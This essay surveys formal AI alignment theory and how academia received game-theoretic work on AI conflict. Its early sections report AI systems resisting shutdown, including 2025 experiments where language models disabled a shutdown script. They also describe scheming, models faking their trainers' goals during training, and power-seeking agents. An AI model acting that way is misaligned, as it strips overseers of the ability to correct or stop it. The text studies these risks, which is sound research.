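In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to formalise corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent that expects to achieve its goal only if it keeps running has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button.

Suppose an agent expects to score 10 by continuing its task. One idea is to give it a bonus of 10 for shutting down when someone presses a button, so that it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. A bonus of 11 would give it a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. With a bonus of exactly 10, though, it has no reason to keep the button working and might build a successor without one. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper, ended without a solution that met all its requirements.

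The concept of corrigibility proved much more useful than the mathematics. In 2025 experiments, some language models disabled a shutdown script after being told partway through a task that they were about to be shut down. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks its models not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or stop them. The request is in ordinary language and includes no bonus for shutting down. Even the failed mathematics may have helped, since Hendrycks and Mazeika count finding dead ends among the ways research can influence future systems.

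In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimisation, which can occur when AI systems are trained. Training searches for a model that scores well. That model may itself search for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the one the trainers intended. This worry depends on people training AI rather than writing it by hand, but not on their using any particular kind of network.

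Experimenters soon produced milder versions of the problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value the keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments. Thorstad notes that many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and none comes close to a goal that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

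The experiments support the worry about wrong goals better than the specific claim that one search runs inside another, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal in a new environment without running any internal search. That was enough for the idea to spread, and by 2025 OpenAI and outside testers were checking models for *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to obey. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed governance framework, uses mesa-optimisation to explain why a model might imitate its trainers' goal during training so that they don't change its real one.

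### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The closest parallel to theorems about AI conflict is a set of theorems about power. They were meant to make precise an informal argument that an AI with almost any goal will want to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help achieve most goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it then chooses between two final states. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to shutdown and the two states in the room, and shutdown gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the agent does best to enter the room. If the room contained 99 final states, shutdown would be best in one case in 100.

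Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state *s* as follows.

> Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before (γ is between 0 and 1). The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, so power in this sense is the ability to do well at many possible goals.

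Suppose that, once the states are relabelled, one state offers every possible future that another does, and perhaps more. Then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Under a further condition, moving towards the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal. Shutdown usually offers the smaller set, because no other state can be reached from it.

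Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect their decisions. But the optimal action doesn't always lead to the most power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because seeking power would be a detour.

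### What the theorems don't show

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they support the conclusion that AIs are likely to disempower humanity. In one reply, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. Either there is an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting states is little help in predicting what a sophisticated agent will do, and Thorstad leans towards the second.

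He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A decent person who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding crimes to this list means that more rearrangements of the person's values would favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. To predict what an AI will want, we have to know something about how people train it.

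*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a related point about a theorem that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published at MIRI in 2015. In their model, an agent divides resources between regions of the universe. If it doesn't care about a region, it strips that region of resources whenever this produces a net gain. It may do the same to a region it cares about if it can gain enough elsewhere. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, so they could give a large weight to the region where humans live. The agent would then bring resources into that region. Building such a preference into a real AI might still be hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be.

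Alex Turner, who led the work on the 2021 theorems, has since criticised it. He had assumed that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward, but he now thinks reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) jokes that he is an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and says his mistaken assumption led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems.

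Turner's post quotes an example by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit its training examples give wrong answers to new sums, so someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail on them. In practice it generalises well, because training doesn't pick a function at random. Turner still likes the 2021 paper as mathematics, and thinks the 2022 paper is more likely to apply to realistic agents.

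Other papers see more value in the theorems about power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He concludes that the claim may not help much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as proven or measured in the limited settings where this is currently possible, but says that nobody knows whether frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

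The proofs still hold, but even their lead author came to doubt that they supported conclusions about trained systems. The theory of AI conflict has a similar weakness, since its theorems apply to language models only if the models treat equivalent games alike or can read each other. Turner and colleagues wanted to predict what AIs would do by default, so it is a serious problem for their work if training produces something else. Work on AI conflict has an advantage here because developers can use a theorem about SPIs to decide what to build, and can try to make their agents meet its assumptions.

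### Theory that reached use

Economists have used theory in this way to design markets. In 1961, William Vickrey analysed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a licence is worth 100 to me and the best rival bid is 80, I gain 20 by bidding 100. Bidding 90 wouldn't lower the price, and I would lose the licence if a rival bid 95. So I do best by bidding what the licence is worth to me.

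In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission began selling radio spectrum through a more complicated auction that kept bidding open on many licences at once. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and R. Preston McAfee did most of the design. McAfee's copy-checking program from the 1980s still has no comparable use.

Kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If Ann's husband can give a kidney to Bob, and Bob's sister can give one to Ann, the two pairs can swap. In 2004, Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for organising such swaps. It built on a 1974 paper about people who trade houses without money. The three then worked with surgeons in New England to set up an exchange.

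Kidney exchange also had a commitment problem. No contract can force someone to donate, so Bob's sister could back out after Bob had received a kidney. In early exchanges, surgeons dealt with this by performing the operations at the same time.

In both cases, an institution wanted the result and could impose the rules. Congress had authorised the Commission to auction spectrum, and companies that wanted a licence had to bid as the Commission required. Hospitals wanted more transplants and controlled the operations. The Commission and the hospitals could also see fairly quickly how well each design worked, by counting revenue or transplants.

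A marketplace where companies' AI agents trade could require every agent to include a renegotiation program, and could measure how many negotiations failed. But nobody can impose such rules in the most important cases of AI conflict, which involve rival states or AIs that have escaped human control. The comparison with market design therefore gives more reason for optimism about commercial disputes than about the catastrophes that motivate most of the research.

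### What the count predicts

The table sorts the seven cases by the most practical use that others have clearly made of each. Some placements are debatable. For example, researchers have tested how language models reason about decision theory, but they could have done so without MIRI's version of it.

| Outcome by late 2026 | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A developer relies on the formal result in a deployed system | None publicly known | 0 |
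| Experimenters and companies use the concept | Corrigibility, mesa-optimisation | 2 |
| People cite the theorem in arguments about risk, while critics dispute its relevance | The 2015 resource theorem, the 2021 power-seeking theorems | 2 |
| Mainly theorists use the work | Logical induction, embedded agency, decision theory | 3 |

A forecast from these numbers depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases we treat as similar. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a short record into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a record of no successes doesn't imply that success is impossible.

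| Reference class | What counts as success | Record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven cases | A developer relies on the formal result | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| The seven cases | Experimenters and companies use the concept | 2 of 7 | 33% |
| The same cases as four programmes | Experimenters and companies use the concept | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Spectrum auctions and kidney exchange | An institution uses the theory | 2 of 2 | 75% |

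The third row counts logical induction, embedded agency and decision theory as one programme, and the two sets of theorems as another. There is a good argument for this, because the same people and funding decisions affected several of the cases. But the second and third rows are based on the same facts, so the difference of 17 percentage points between them shows how imprecise these forecasts are.

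The last row is the least reliable, because auctions and kidney exchange are famous for having worked. Most papers on auction theory never changed how an auction was run. The alignment cases are biased in the same way, though less so, since people remember corrigibility partly because it spread. If ten other concepts from the same years were never taken up and have been forgotten, the record for concepts would be 2 of 17 and the forecast would fall to 16%.

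The short follow-up has the opposite effect, making the alignment research look less useful than it may turn out to be. About 30 years passed between the paper on trading houses and organised kidney exchange, and 33 between Vickrey's paper and the first spectrum auction. The house-trading paper would have looked like a failure after 11 years, the age of the corrigibility paper now. Logical induction may yet prove useful in the 2040s. The theory of AI conflict may not have that long to become useful, because of the risk of lock-out.

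## How academic game theory and computer science received the work

Academics outside the small group of AI conflict researchers could shorten that wait. They can check the proofs and question the assumptions, and they teach and advise people who later build software or design markets. Their interest is also better evidence of the work's value than praise from within the group, whose members share funders and often write papers together.

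Economists and computer scientists first studied commitments that depend on each other in order to understand contracts and online markets, not AI risk. Researchers who worry about AI later adopted the same mathematics. An economist may therefore admire a theorem about contracts and have no opinion on surrogate goals.

### Contracts that depend on other contracts

Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. He gave a precise meaning to promises of the form "I will cooperate if you will". But he considered only players who each choose a single program, and left random choices between programs for later work.

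*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) filled this gap for two-player games. A 2007 draft, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither does, both get 0. The firms would like to toss a coin to decide who enters, which would give each of them 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does. The most both firms can get this way is about 2.78 each on average.

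In the solution, each firm submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, a device adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Firm 1 enters if the result is below 0.5, and otherwise firm 2 enters. As long as one firm picks its number at random, the other can't influence the odds. If the plans differ, each firm plays its fallback, which is to enter, and a firm that deviates gets at most 1.

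Kalai and colleagues also dealt with promises that contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both adverts. So in their model, a promise must depend on the other side's promise, not on its final action. For example, each shop could post a price of $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price. Both would then sell at $450.

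Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, added private information. Their contracts can depend on one another's Gödel codes, which are numbers that encode a contract's full text. If the players know all the facts, the result is another folk theorem. If they have private information, these contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, extended the approach to cases where several principals, such as rival manufacturers, offer contracts to the same agents. By the time Celik and Peters wrote *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, economists could treat this work as an established literature and Tennenholtz as the person who had made the idea precise.

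This work did well by academic standards. Peters and Szentes published in *Econometrica* and Szentes in *The Review of Economic Studies*, two of the most prestigious journals in economics.

### The papers motivated by AI

The AI-motivated work began in 2014 with FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. According to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016), some readers objected that the methods relied on infinite computation and might not work on real computers. Critch answered them with a version that limits proof length, which a logic journal published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

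The table shows where the main papers since then have appeared.

| Work | Subject | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | Cooperation by simulation | *Theory and Decision*, 2018 |
| Critch | Cooperation by length-limited proof | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | SPIs for delegates | AAMAS conference, 2021; journal version, 2022 |
| *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* | Programs that can reveal private information | AAAI conference, 2023 |
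| Cooper and colleagues | Simulation with many players | AAAI conference, 2025 |
| DiGiovanni and colleagues | SPIs by renegotiation | AAMAS conference, 2025 |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld | SPIs by token game | Workshop at AAMAS, 2025 |

AAAI is a large general AI conference, and AAMAS specialises in multi-agent systems. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at such conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review. Other work remained in draft. The Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list includes three working papers by Clifton from 2020 and 2021, one of them on how bargainers could agree on a shared model of their situation.

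The AI-motivated researchers can publish in respected computer science, logic and decision theory venues, but none of the papers in the table appeared in a leading economics journal.

The two literatures overlap in places. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* builds on the model by Kalai and colleagues. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the paper as the first study of program equilibrium with private information. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a program, because Peters and Szentes had studied contracts that depend on each other's text, also with private information, about a decade earlier.

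SPIs also raise questions that computer scientists already know how to study. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether players can get an SPI just by giving up some of their actions, so no known method is fast for every large game. Checking one particular proposal is about as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. For token games that use lotteries, a computer can decide fairly quickly whether an SPI exists.

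### Who cites and uses it

MaRDI, an online portal for mathematical research, lists 20 works that cite Tennenholtz. Three are by the researchers motivated by AI: Critch's paper, Oesterheld's paper on simulation, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Conitzer. Tennenholtz co-wrote another. Most of the rest are by economists and computer scientists interested in other topics, such as auctions, congestion and competing sellers.

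In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (2013), the computer scientists Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge credited program equilibrium to Howard and Tennenholtz and called it "one of the most ingenious and potentially far-reaching applications" of computer science to game theory.

MaRDI lists one related item for Oesterheld's 2018 paper, apparently a citation. That count must be incomplete, because at least two of the AAAI papers in the table build on this work. The portal evidently misses many conference papers, so its numbers understate interest among computer scientists. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 28 citations for Peters and Szentes, but it counts citations from different publications, so the figures don't show which paper has had more influence.

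Sauerberg and Oesterheld's literature reviews are more informative about the reception of SPIs than citation counts are. In 2025, they knew of only one other published work on SPIs besides the paper that introduced the idea. In their 2026 paper, they name four earlier works, all by some combination of Oesterheld, Conitzer, Sauerberg, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. After five years, then, almost all work on the theory of SPIs still came from the people who started it and their close colleagues.

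Open-source game theory has attracted more new researchers. Duclaux and colleagues work mainly at ETH Zürich, with co-authors at Oxford, Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. They settled an open question and brought in information design, the study in economics of what a designer should let each player know. At the University of Washington, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for open-source games and tested a program inspired by Oesterheld's work on similar agents.

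Both groups are new to the theory but share its focus on AI. Several members of the Zürich team also belong to EuroSafeAI, and the Washington researchers present their work as a contribution to cooperative AI. Their interest shows that the theory can spread among people who worry about AI, but it's weaker evidence that game theorists in general find it important.

### Too many equilibria

Critics have long complained that folk theorems predict almost nothing because they permit almost any outcome. Kalai and colleagues concede part of this, noting that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to achieve anything better than minimax payoffs, because the two players' plans have to match.

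They suggest letting players commit quickly to a default plan, such as the one with the highest total payoff. This would work well for the two firms if both agreed on what counts as the total. It doesn't settle Chicken, where every outcome except the crash totals 6, and it requires a common scale for the players' payoffs, which rivals might also dispute.

In *Commitment Design*, the economist Siyang Xiong (2018) treats the rules for making commitments as something to design, and claims that some set of rules can always achieve an efficient outcome. He contrasts this with the folk theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which also permits inefficient outcomes. His draft is marked preliminary. Even if the result is correct, someone has to choose the rules, and in Chicken the drivers could disagree about which efficient outcome those rules should favour.

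Researchers motivated by AI largely accept the criticism. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will choose "arguably unsolvable". They present safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) as a way to avoid it, although choosing among SPIs remains a problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues based their partial answer on work by the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied what players can achieve by talking before a game. Rabin showed that negotiators get at least a certain minimum payoff if they know each other's strategies, but may get less if their expectations are wrong. Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions about punishment, their renegotiating programs secure this minimum for each player even if the players' expectations are wrong.

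### Who can see the commitment

The theorems also require commitments that the other side can observe. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, and Xiong asks where commitment devices would come from.

Economists argued about whether a commitment must be observed to matter long before anyone applied the question to AI. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument that hiring a delegate can't really change the outcome if the other side doesn't see the delegate's instructions. A 1997 paper by Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai found that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, even unobserved delegation can change payoffs a lot. Secret commitments can therefore still be useful, depending on how rational play is defined.

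One reply is that players may need to observe much less than a full program. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and fights everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's type, both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers, and the divorce is amicable. This works only if the lawyers' reputations are accurate and a client cannot privately tell a flexible lawyer to fight.

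Another reply is to use token games, whose commitments an observer can check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that nearly any form of outside enforcement already requires commitments that can be checked, since a court can't punish a breach that nobody can detect.

Kalai and colleagues observe that whoever builds their devices has to know which actions are available to the players, but not what the players want. The operator of an online marketplace could therefore provide one without asking companies to reveal their payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass suitable laws of their own. They don't claim that such laws would match their model, in which each side reads the other's program exactly, and they leave weaker versions of that assumption for later work.

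### Whether people play equivalent games alike

SPIs also assume that players treat isomorphic games alike, which game theorists have good reasons to doubt. Thomas Schelling pointed out that when two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say "heads", although the payoffs don't favour it. Labels help people coordinate, so an isomorphic game with different labels might lead them to a different outcome.

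The assumption does have a respectable precedent. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, required their theory of equilibrium selection to give the same answer for isomorphic games. But they were describing ideally rational players, and a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) has to work for the actual players, who may not be ideally rational.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld limit their assumptions in some ways. Their definition keeps each player in the same role in both games, so the theory doesn't depend on a merchant behaving like a bandit. Designers can also keep the labels, as when drivers write "dare" on a piece of paper instead of daring on the road. The general framework also allows looser assumptions, for example that an outcome in the old game corresponds to one of two outcomes in the new one. An SPI is then safer to rely on because it must be an improvement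 in both cases, though this also makes it harder to find.

Their 2026 paper builds the assumption into the definition of an SPI. This simplifies the theory, but a critic who thinks labels matter will now object to the definition instead of the proof, a dispute that renegotiation programs avoid.

The first SPI paper also dealt with players who assign no probabilities to how their delegates will play. Economists usually assume that players do assign such probabilities and maximise their expected payoff, and DiGiovanni and colleagues wrote their paper partly to show that SPIs make sense for these players too.

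### What a good reception would show

Publication in a good journal or conference shows that competent reviewers found a result new, interesting and probably correct. Reviewers rarely ask whether a company could use the result next year. Peters and Szentes's paper was received about as well as a theory paper can be, but 13 years after *Econometrica* published it, Hammond and colleagues wrote that code-reading agents still had no practical applications.

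Indifference is just as hard to interpret. An economist may ignore SPIs because the assumptions seem wrong, because threats between AIs seem remote, or because a theorem about improving on an unknown default doesn't fit the usual models. Only the first would give an AI developer reason to lose interest. So few people have written about SPIs that many economists have probably never heard of them.

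Academic interest would be most useful if it led experts to test the assumptions that reviewers take for granted. Experimental economists, for instance, have long studied how the wording of a game changes people's choices, and could have people play Chicken and its token version for real money and compare how often they dare in each.
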